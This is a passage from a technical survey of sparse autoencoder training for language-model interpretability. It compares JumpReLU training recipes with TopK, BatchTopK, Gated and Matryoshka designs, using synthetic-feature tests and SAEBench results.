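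The constant $c$ needs to suit the size of the activations. If all lengths were ten times smaller, many latents would sit on the steep part of the curve and shrink. A commenter on *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, who trained transcoders (SAE-like models that predict a layer's output from its input) for Qwen 3, found $c$ harder to calibrate after a change to the decoder norms in the penalty widened the range of norms.

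### Keeping latents alive

The third term, which Conerly and colleagues call the pre-act loss, acts on latents that are off. They report that it greatly helped reduce dead latents. Its weight, λ_P, is only 0.000003, partly because almost every latent is off on almost every token, so the small contributions add up.

Which parameters the pre-act loss trains depends on whether $f_i$ in its formula is the activation or the pre-activation. The printed formula uses the activation, which is zero for an inactive latent. The loss then lowers the threshold and shortens the decoder column, but JumpReLU blocks its gradient to the encoder. If $f_i$ should be the pre-activation, as the loss's name suggests, the loss also raises the encoder bias and turns the encoder direction towards the inputs on which the latent is off.

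Under both readings, a dead latent keeps moving until it becomes active again, whereas in DeepMind's loss it gets no gradient. The tiny weight is probably enough because Adam rescales gradients. A dead latent has no other gradients, so even a very small one can move it at close to the full learning rate. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, its threshold would halve in about 3,500 steps. For a healthy latent, the gradients from the other two terms are much larger, so this one has little effect.

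The bias initialisation serves the same purpose. Anthropic sets each bias from data so that every latent starts out active on the same share of inputs, which is 7.6% in an SAE with 131,000 latents. DeepMind's zero biases don't guarantee this. If the activations share a large common component, latents pointing along it start out always on, and those pointing against it always off.

Anthropic's schedule raises λ_S linearly from zero until the last step. DeepMind's original warm-up took about 0.5% of a run of 8 billion tokens, and *Gemma Scope 2* lengthens it to 50,000 steps. Anthropic's schedule gives latents far more time to become useful, but λ_S is still rising as the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of the run, so the thresholds may not fully adjust to the final λ_S.

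### Which version is easier to train

A researcher who added Anthropic's method to the SAELens library wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that DeepMind's version needs about 2 billion training tokens. For the first billion or so, according to the post, L0 hardly falls and a larger λ seems to do nothing, so the run looks broken. The researcher had also never got it to work on a toy model. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to λ, training needed far fewer tokens, and toy models worked. These claims rest on the researcher's experience, as the post contains no side-by-side runs of the two methods.

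Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAELens documentation, gives similar advice. It recommends 2 billion tokens or more for DeepMind's loss and describes the tanh version as a bit easier to train but with more hyperparameters. The post's author works on the same library, so the two sources are probably not independent.

The documentation's example settings suggest an explanation that doesn't involve the encoder. For DeepMind's loss, the example has inputs with 1,024 coordinates and a mean length of 32, and sets both ε and the starting threshold to 0.01. DeepMind's own value of 0.001 would be 0.032 on that scale, so the example's window is about a third as wide as DeepMind's, and 1/200 as wide as the tanh example's. The threshold also has to grow a lot. With the example's λ of 5, the threshold of an ideal latent with a unit-length decoder column settles at $\sqrt{5}$, or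 about 2.2, which is 224 times its starting value. If training updates the threshold's logarithm at DeepMind's learning rate, reaching that value takes at least 77,000 updates, or about 320 million tokens in batches of 4,096.

A larger λ wouldn't shorten this, because Adam limits the step size no matter how large the gradient is. This matches the complaint that raising λ has no visible effect for a long time. Decode Research also advises users whose L0 doesn't fall to increase ε and possibly the starting threshold, which would help if this explanation is right.

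Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide better evidence. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with DeepMind's procedure, using the λ controller and a learning rate of 0.0003. They set ε and the starting threshold to 1, which is about 36 times DeepMind's values after adjusting for the scale of their inputs. They report good performance and few dead latents. So the original loss can train SAEs on synthetic data without a sparsity gradient to the encoder, although they too changed several settings at once.

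DeepMind preferred to have the sparsity penalty train only the thresholds, while Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic say they let the gradient flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters. The two groups may have been doing different things, so their choices don't necessarily conflict. A pseudo-derivative for the encoder would count tokens in a window around the threshold, including those where the latent is just off. Anthropic's printed derivative with respect to the pre-activation has no window; it is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, as in DeepMind's JumpReLU. By these formulas, the sparsity penalty trains Anthropic's encoder only through the slope of tanh on active latents, a setup that DeepMind's team didn't describe testing.

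Even if both groups had tried the same gradient, too much else differs for a comparison of the recipes to settle the matter:

| | DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ for each active latent | λ_S tanh(4a) for each active latent |
| Parameters the sparsity penalty trains | thresholds | thresholds, encoder and decoder columns |
| Term for inactive latents | none | pre-act loss |
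| Encoder biases at the start | zero | set from data |
| Warm-up of λ | first 10,000 steps | whole run |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.0002 by default |

The window, starting threshold, batch size and momentum differ as well. No published experiment appears to vary only the encoder's sparsity gradient. DeepMind kept its original ε, starting threshold and learning rate for *Gemma Scope 2*, eight months after Anthropic's update, so the older settings work for a group that can do long training runs.

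For smaller runs, Anthropic's recipe is the safer starting point, though its advantage may come from its wider window and faster-moving thresholds. The recipe also lets L0 vary with the data. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a wide range of λ_S values gave an L0 near the true number of active features in a toy model, whereas with a fixed-target loss the user must know that number in advance.

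## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data lets researchers check directly whether an SAE has found the true features. They can't do this with a language model, because nobody knows how many features are active on a given token or which directions they point in. To make the synthetic data, a program chooses the feature directions and creates each input by adding up a subset of them. Researchers then compare the trained latents with these known features. The tests show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well with latents that match none of the features, especially when its L0 is too low.

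### When L0 is below the true number of features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build inputs from features at right angles to each other. Each feature has its own probability of being present and a strength that varies from input to input, and some features tend to occur together or apart. The true L0 is the average number of features present per input.

Their smallest dataset has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature correlates at 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. When another SAE started at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8, its latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they picked up a negative amount, and with no correlation they picked up none. Below an L0 of about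 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

A larger dataset has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar test with 20 features, in which an L0 of 5 gave correct latents and an L0 of 4 gave mixtures. All these results come from BatchTopK SAEs, whose L0 can be set exactly, and the evidence for JumpReLU is less direct.

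A case with two features shows why mixing pays. Suppose both features have strength 1. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest, so the true L0 is 1.2. If only one latent can be active per input, the squared errors are:

| Directions of the two latents | First feature alone | Both features | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), the correct ones | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
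| (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows come from *Sparse but Wrong*. In the third row, turning the other latent removes the error entirely. The correct directions do worst because one latent has to account for two features on 40% of the inputs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for TopK SAEs. If some inputs have more than K features present, tilting a correct latent slightly towards an omitted feature lowers the average error. The proof doesn't explain the negative amounts in the five-feature test, because all strengths are positive and its formula therefore always gives a tilt towards the omitted feature. The mismatch probably arises because the SAEs in the proof have no biases. A trained decoder bias can supply the average amount of whatever is missing, so each active latent only has to correct the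 difference from that average. The difference is negative for a feature that tends to be absent when the latent is active.

A JumpReLU SAE has no limit on the number of active latents, but a threshold higher than the strength of a real feature puts the same pressure on the decoder. The reconstruction then leaves out that feature, and the decoder columns of the active latents shift to compensate.

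The L0 penalty can also favor mixing when no features are missing, as with the merged latent described earlier. In the two-feature example, the second feature never appears alone. With no limit on active latents, the correct directions reconstruct every input with an average L0 of 1.2. The directions in the last row also reconstruct every input if the encoder switches the first latent off when the second feature is present. Their average L0 is only 0.8, so their loss is lower for every positive λ.

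In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature, such as "animal", stays off when a more specific feature, such as "dog", is present, because the "dog" latent's direction already includes the "animal" direction. Tuning the L0 penalty coefficient λ can't prevent absorption in a case like this.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse latents

For the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the true feature directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE whose latents were all mixtures of features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. A plot of fidelity against sparsity would therefore favour the wrong SAE at all three L0 values.

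Part of the gap at an L0 of 5 probably comes from the decoder bias rather than from mixing. The hand-built SAE has a decoder bias of zero, while a trained bias can add the average of the omitted features without changing any latent's direction. If the strengths are around 1, this accounts for roughly a third of the gap, which still leaves a substantial reward for mixing.

A JumpReLU SAE that reconstructs better than another SAE at the same L0 may have better latents, or it may just be better at mixing features. The comparison is least reliable at very low L0, where omitted features are most common, so an advantage there is weak evidence that a method has found the model's features.

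### Detecting a wrong L0

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the true features, which is to measure the mean absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if two unit-length latents track unrelated features but each has a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0.

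On the 50-feature data, the mean similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0 of 11 and changed little just above it. JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe showed broadly the same pattern. This suggests that a wrong L0 causes mixing in JumpReLU SAEs too, although the test did not measure how well the latents matched the true features.

The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width, so an L0 that suits one SAE may not suit another of a different width, even on the same data. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the lowest similarity was at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even then, the latents were imperfect, because a narrow SAE mixes in features for which it has no latent.

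Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled property of the text, peaked at an L0 near 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that these SAEs are too sparse.

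The agreement with probing is the best evidence for this conclusion, because the proof behind the similarity measure assumes that the true features are at right angles. A language model might instead represent related concepts with similar directions, and an SAE that recovered them would then have a higher similarity than one that forced them apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, because some of the curves have a wide, shallow minimum.

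Because λ sets L0 only indirectly, using the check with JumpReLU means training SAEs at several values of λ and comparing their decoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise the similarity, which worked on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They also found that letting L0 fall too low, even temporarily, could leave an SAE stuck in a poor solution. JumpReLU training with low starting thresholds approaches the right L0 from above, which is safer, but a sparsity controller that overshoots could still push L0 too low and leave the SAE stuck.

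### Whether JumpReLU settles at the true L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, JumpReLU SAEs reached an L0 near the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ_S. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* presents the same toy result but adds that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty settle at the true L0 much more consistently. A learned threshold is therefore not necessary for an SAE to settle near the true L0.

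The slope formula for the original loss suggests why L0 might stay the same as λ changes. Suppose a feature's strength is always between 0.8 and 1.2, and the latent's pre-activation never exceeds 0.3 when the feature is absent. A threshold below 0.3 rises for any λ, because switching the latent on for an absent feature only adds error. No pre-activations fall between 0.3 and 0.8, so a threshold there has no gradient and doesn't move. It moves into the feature's range only if λ is above about 0.64, the squared error removed by an activation of 0.8, so every smaller λ gives the same L0. Anthropic's tanh penalty is nearly constant for strong activations, so it should behave similarly in that range.

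This explanation depends on a gap between noise and signal. If a language model's features vary continuously from weak to strong, there may be no gap, and L0 would fall gradually as λ rises. A plateau in toy data is therefore no reason to expect a reasonable λ to give the right L0 on a real model.

The toy results also don't show whether different latents learned different thresholds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined this only in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The JumpReLU thresholds became more spread out as L0 rose, and at high L0 the JumpReLU SAEs did much better on sparse probing than BatchTopK SAEs. They suspect that separate thresholds are the reason, since a single threshold may make some latents active too often and others not often enough.

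This can't be confirmed from the thresholds alone, because encoder biases also affect when a latent switches on. A BatchTopK SAE can use its biases to vary the cut-off between latents, and in these experiments its biases varied more than JumpReLU's. BatchTopK's disadvantage may be that a bias shifts the activation as well as the cut-off, as in the earlier ReLU example. The training losses also differed, so the probing result doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds.

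### A larger benchmark with known features

Toy datasets with 5 or 50 features leave out much of what makes a language model's activations difficult. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026 as a larger, standard test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The most common features have a base probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, and about 34 are present on an average input.

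The dataset arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 hierarchical trees, which makes absorption possible. Each feature in a tree can have up to four more specific child features. A child can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never appear together. Random correlations also link features across the dataset.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow to represent every feature. If it learned only the 4,096 most common features, its L0 would be about 25. Training uses 200 million samples and takes 15 to 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, so researchers can repeat each run with several random seeds.

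Two scores measure recovery of the true features, and both equal 1 when recovery is perfect. F1 evaluates each latent as a detector for the true feature with the most similar direction. It combines precision (the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active). The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions.

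The comparison includes two designs not yet described here. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, in this case the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096, and requires each group to reconstruct the input by itself. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages on the benchmark's website:

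| SAE | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

JumpReLU clearly outperforms the L1 design and performs about as well as BatchTopK. It reconstructs slightly better than BatchTopK, but its directions are slightly further from the true ones. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs worse than both but recovers the features best. Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction and the worst F1, so good reconstruction does not reliably indicate good recovery, even at an L0 of 25.

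Matryoshka SAEs use the same activation function as BatchTopK SAEs, so their lead probably comes from their loss function. Their smallest groups have to represent general features without the more specific latents in later groups, which discourages absorption. One could apply the same loss to JumpReLU SAEs, so the result isn't an argument against learned thresholds.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK both have a much higher F1 at an L0 of 20 than at the nominally correct 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. If specific latents partly replace general ones, the SAE needs fewer active latents, and the extra ones at 25 are more often false positives. But JumpReLU's MCC is higher at 25 (0.753) than at 20 (0.743). The number of features present therefore doesn't determine the best L0 by itself, because the choice also depends on whether one cares more about when the latents are active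 or about their directions.

No SAE in the table comes close to linear detectors trained with labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one such detector for each of the 4,096 most common features and got an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information for a linear encoder to detect these features, and the SAEs fall short because their training doesn't lead them to the right encoder.

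### How far the benchmark's results carry over

The benchmark mainly tests how JumpReLU SAEs perform once they are trained well. The λ controller described earlier steered each run to its target L0, so the results don't show whether JumpReLU would have reached a suitable L0 without it. JumpReLU also needed some tuning to work. In an earlier version of the paper, Anthropic's default settings left about 200 of the 4,096 latents dead, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the starting threshold, the initial decoder length and the term that revives dead latents. They saw similar numbers of dead latents on GPT-2 small, so the problem isn't specific to synthetic data.

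The earlier version used a modified form of Anthropic's recipe, and JumpReLU scored slightly below BatchTopK at high L0. The current version uses DeepMind's loss with retuned settings, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK score about the same. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of recipe or the amount of tuning. The large gap between these two designs and the L1 design is harder to explain that way.

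The data may also suit thresholds unusually well. In the standard benchmark, the average strength of a feature is between 4 and 5, with a standard deviation typically about 0.5, so most features are either absent or clearly present. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the standard deviation, up to 10, F1 and variance explained fell for every design. At the highest standard deviations, the L1 SAEs had the best MCC, and they don't know why. JumpReLU's advantage over L1 in recovering directions therefore depends on how feature strengths vary, and nobody knows that distribution for a language model.

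Every feature in these datasets is a single direction, and the features' contributions add together. Language models may represent some concepts in other ways, such as positions around a circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Even under those conditions, JumpReLU's scores are well short of perfect. Success would have been weaker evidence than failure, because the datasets' correlations, hierarchy and number of features are guesses about what a language model contains.

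## Comparisons with TopK and Gated designs on language model activations

Researchers compare SAE designs on language model activations by how well they reconstruct the activations at equal L0 and how useful their latents are in practical tasks. In DeepMind's 2024 comparison, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and matched or slightly outperformed TopK SAEs. In later tests, JumpReLU also outperformed Gated, but TopK or BatchTopK often matched or outperformed JumpReLU.

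### The Gated encoder as a JumpReLU encoder

A Gated SAE whose two encoder paths share their directions can compute exactly the same functions as a JumpReLU SAE. For one latent, let $u$ be the inner product of the input with the shared encoder direction. The gate opens when $u + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$, and the magnitude path returns $z = e^{r}u + b_{\text{mag}}$, where $r$ is a learned scale. Rewriting the gate's condition in terms of $z$ gives

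$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r}\,b_{\text{gate}}$$

The latent therefore returns $z$ above $\theta$ and zero below it, as a JumpReLU does. For example, if $e^r = 2$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -0.5$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = 0.1$, the threshold is 1.1. An input with $u = 0.6$ opens the gate, and the latent returns $z = 1.3$. An input with $u = 0.4$ gives $z = 0.9$ and leaves the gate closed, so the latent returns zero. If $\theta$ is negative, the magnitude path's ReLU sets any negative $z$ to zero, so the latent is an ordinary ReLU latent. Any JumpReLU latent can also be converted to a Gated one by setting $r = 0$, $b_{\text{mag}} = b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{gate}} = b_{\text{enc}} - \theta$.

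Any difference in quality between the two designs must therefore come from training. A Gated SAE learns its gate biases only from the L1 penalty and the auxiliary reconstruction. The L1 penalty shrinks the gate values used in that reconstruction, so training picks the threshold that suits a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, even though the Gated SAE's final output has no shrinkage. JumpReLU's threshold gradient instead depends on how λ compares with the error that the latent actually removes.

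DeepMind's team suspected that a Gated SAE is approximately a JumpReLU SAE trained with an L1 penalty. This fits their recollection that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 made JumpReLU's trade-off worse, bringing it to about the level of a Gated SAE's or lower.

### Fixed and variable numbers of latents

TopK differs from JumpReLU in a more basic way, because its cut-off changes from token to token to keep the number of active latents fixed. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed letting this number vary between tokens by keeping the largest $n \times K$ activations across a batch of $n$ tokens.

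A batch of two tokens shows the benefit. Suppose each token could use four latents, whose decoder columns are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Leaving out an activation of size $a$ then adds $a^2$ to the squared error. With $K = 2$:

| | Available activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.55, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Technical term | 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 |
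| Total squared error left | | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Both methods use four latents in total, but BatchTopK leaves about half as much error. A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 0.25 would select the same latents as BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues found that a trained BatchTopK SAE varies the number of active latents by token, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The distribution has a peak at the low end, which comes from the marker that begins each text.

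If the batch limit stayed in place after training, a token's latents would depend on which other tokens were in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as a threshold for all latents. This makes the trained BatchTopK SAE a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* describes the same conversion.

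| | Gated | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token | varies | always K | varies | varies |
| Cut-off after training | one per latent | one per token | one for all latents | one per latent |
| How the user sets L0 | by tuning λ | directly | directly, as an average | by tuning λ or with a target penalty |
| Extra work in each training step | second pass through the decoder | partial sort for each token | partial sort for the batch | none |

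### Training cost and the cost of finding λ

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give more efficient training as a reason to prefer JumpReLU. A JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with its own threshold, while TopK has to find the K largest of 131,000 pre-activations on every token. They don't report training times, and the difference may be small in practice, since their own TopK SAEs used an approximate search that was much faster than exact sorting and gave similar results.

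Finding a λ that gives the desired L0 can take several training runs, which can matter more than the compute needed for each step. Bussmann and colleagues call this a major drawback of JumpReLU, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) repeats the objection in nearly the same words. The objection applies much less to the target penalties described earlier than to the original loss. It also matters less to a researcher who wants SAEs at different sparsities, because a sweep over λ produces them anyway.

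### DeepMind's comparison in 2024

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the base Gemma 2 9B model. They took activations after layers 9, 20 and 31 from the residual stream, the attention sublayer's output and the MLP's output. They trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, by which point its training curve had flattened.

The comparison covers nine combinations of layer and site, with λ varied for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs and K varied for TopK SAEs. The automated ratings cover 154 of the SAEs, with five or six sparsity levels per design, so each curve probably has about that many points. Delta LM loss was measured on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens), leaving out padding and the markers for the start and end of a text.

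The TopK SAEs used an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that revives dead latents by training up to 512 of them to reconstruct the remaining error. It slightly improved fidelity. The Gated SAEs were trained in two ways. One used the original L1 loss and periodically reset dead latents. The other weighted each activation by the length of its decoder column and let the auxiliary term train the decoder, which made the resets unnecessary.

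At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had a lower delta LM loss than Gated SAEs. They were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. The pattern was similar at all three sites. The paper also plots FVU against L0 but does not discuss those results separately, so its ranking is based mainly on delta LM loss.

Few JumpReLU or TopK latents were dead, meaning active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. The team measured this on about 10 million tokens, so a dead latent was active at most once. With the original Gated loss, around 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 despite the resets, leaving about 79,000 of 131,000 usable. Dead latents can't explain JumpReLU's whole lead, because the revised Gated loss avoided this problem but had a trade-off between sparsity and fidelity similar to that of the original loss.

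The team also measured how evenly the active latents share their influence on the model's output. For each active latent, they multiplied its activation by the slope of the correct next token's score along the latent's decoder direction. They turned the sizes of these products into shares $p_i$ and computed

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of active latents. If four latents have equal shares, $r$ is 1. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, $r$ is 0.64, as if about 2.6 latents were sharing the influence equally. In all three designs, influence was more evenly spread at higher L0, most strongly in TopK SAEs. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs were nearly identical except in the residual stream at layer 31. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of latent quality, since a latent with little effect on the next token may still represent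 a real feature.

### How much the 2024 result supports

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because it takes less compute to train. They developed JumpReLU themselves, and may have favoured it slightly by training every design without momentum, a setting they had tuned on JumpReLU. The effect of this choice was slight, but so was JumpReLU's lead over TopK, and they don't report how much results vary across random seeds, so we can't tell whether the lead exceeds that variation.

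"Jumping Ahead" lists its use of a single model as a limitation. Preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results, but the paper doesn't include them.

JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs may also depend on a small group of latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are more common in JumpReLU SAEs, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues think that removing them might move JumpReLU's curve closer to the Gated one.

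Bussmann and colleagues also object that DeepMind directly compared SAEs with "significantly different sparsity levels". This could affect the human ratings of latents, for which DeepMind chose the SAEs whose L0 was closest to 20, 75 and 150. It matters less for fidelity, because DeepMind's paper plots fidelity against L0, so readers can compare SAEs at the same L0.

### Later tests of reconstruction

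In December 2024, Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on two smaller models, using the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained on a billion tokens and chose λ to bring JumpReLU's L0 close to 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower squared error and delta LM loss at every sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower squared error at every sparsity, but JumpReLU had lower delta LM loss at 32 and 64 active latents.

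This test may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage. Bussmann and colleagues used DeepMind's window width of 0.001 but don't mention scaling their inputs to match. They also trained on an eighth as many tokens as DeepMind and kept Adam's momentum at 0.9. Still, many users would train an SAE in a similar way, so the result is useful evidence of how JumpReLU performs without careful tuning.

The largest comparison came a few months later. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE and scaled the inputs as DeepMind does. Below an L0 of 100, the designs ranked as follows on loss recovered, from best to worst:

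1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. p-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to L0
7. ReLU with an L1 penalty

Between 100 and 500 active latents, the differences among the first five mostly disappeared. The ranking confirms DeepMind's finding that JumpReLU beats Gated, but reverses DeepMind's ranking of JumpReLU and TopK.

Shorter training may have caused the reversal. Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of DeepMind's amount and a quarter of the minimum that the SAELens documentation recommends for DeepMind's loss. They found that most scores nearly reached their final level within 50 million tokens, but they checked this only for TopK and ReLU SAEs. A short run probably hurts JumpReLU more than TopK, because JumpReLU's thresholds move slowly, while TopK enforces its limit from the first step.

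A 2026 paper that reused these SAEs provides exact figures for some of them. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, evaluated three of the Pythia-160M SAEs with 4,096 latents. Two of them have almost the same L0:

| | L0 | Squared error (× 100) | Delta LM loss | Latents active at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 122 | 2.60 | 0.404 | 76.2% |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 81.0% |
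| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 | 99.5% |

TopK has a 3% lower squared error, helped by five extra active latents, while JumpReLU has a 7% lower delta LM loss. Bussmann and colleagues saw the same disagreement between the two measures on Gemma 2 2B. Which design does better can therefore depend on the measure, and DeepMind mainly used delta LM loss. It isn't clear why JumpReLU would do relatively better on that measure. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since TopK was ahead in SAEBench's low-L0 range on loss recovered, which is based on the same change in the model's loss.

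The last column suggests that some of SAEBench's JumpReLU SAEs trained poorly. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 314, only 26.1% of latents were ever active on the Pythia evaluation data. With 65,536 latents and an L0 near 640, only 1.7% were active, or about 1,100 latents. DeepMind's SAEs didn't have this problem. It isn't unique to JumpReLU, since only 23.3% of latents were active in a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 640. On Gemma 2 2B, which SAEBench used for its main results, 96.2% of latents were active in a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 712.

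The comparisons are not fully independent. Neel Nanda co-wrote *Jumping Ahead*, the BatchTopK paper and SAEBench, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote *Jumping Ahead* and SAEBench. This overlap makes it unlikely that the later papers were biased against JumpReLU. The tests support preferring JumpReLU to Gated SAEs, and both to ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The differences between JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK are small enough that a different training recipe, model or measure could change their ranking.

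### Whether the ranking carries over to practical tasks

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they doubted that small gains in reconstruction make SAEs more useful. Besides loss recovered and an automated rating of how well a description predicts a latent's activity, the benchmark has six tests of what the latents represent:

- Sparse probing mostly uses a single latent for each labelled property, such as French or a positive review.
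- The absorption test uses first letters, and checks how far other latents have absorbed a feature such as "begins with S".
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, and tests whether deleting a few gender latents corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents for one category and checks that the classifier for that category gets worse while the others do not.
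- RAVEL copies latents from one entity to another to change a single fact. For example, the model should come to place Paris in Japan and still report that people there speak French.
- Unlearning suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and tests whether the model forgets that subject without losing other knowledge.

In the test for spurious correlation removal, for example, Karvonen and colleagues train a biased classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed by recognising gender. They then test it on all four combinations of gender and profession. If deleting 20 gender latents raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained properly on profession reaches 95%, the score is (75 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.43. An SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of latents scores poorly, even if it reconstructs the activations well.

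SAEs that ranked higher on reconstruction did not reliably rank higher on other measures. The Matryoshka SAE ranked fifth on fidelity at low L0 but was best on five of the eight measures, especially between 40 and 200 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of this hierarchical design at 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had worse absorption scores. The ReLU SAE had the worst fidelity but gave the best sparse probing results of all at 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200.

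JumpReLU did better than the ReLU SAE on absorption, spurious correlation removal, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, as did every other design. Karvonen and colleagues don't single out JumpReLU as better or worse than TopK on these tests, so a lead of a few percent in reconstruction gives little reason to expect its latents to be more useful than TopK's.

Width had a similar effect. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction improved and absorption got worse for every design, though absorption got only slightly worse in the Matryoshka SAE. Spurious correlation removal also got worse for most designs. A wider SAE tends to split a general feature into specific ones, which lowers reconstruction error but spreads a concept over more latents. A learned threshold doesn't prevent this, because it only determines when a latent is active. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage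 comes from its loss function, as it did on synthetic data.

The practical tests also have weaknesses. Sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range, so they separate designs poorly. SAEs scored better on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation at an L0 above 400, so a small mismatch in L0 can look like a difference between designs. JumpReLU, Gated and the other penalty-trained SAEs did not hit SAEBench's L0 targets exactly. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents gender and profession less clearly.

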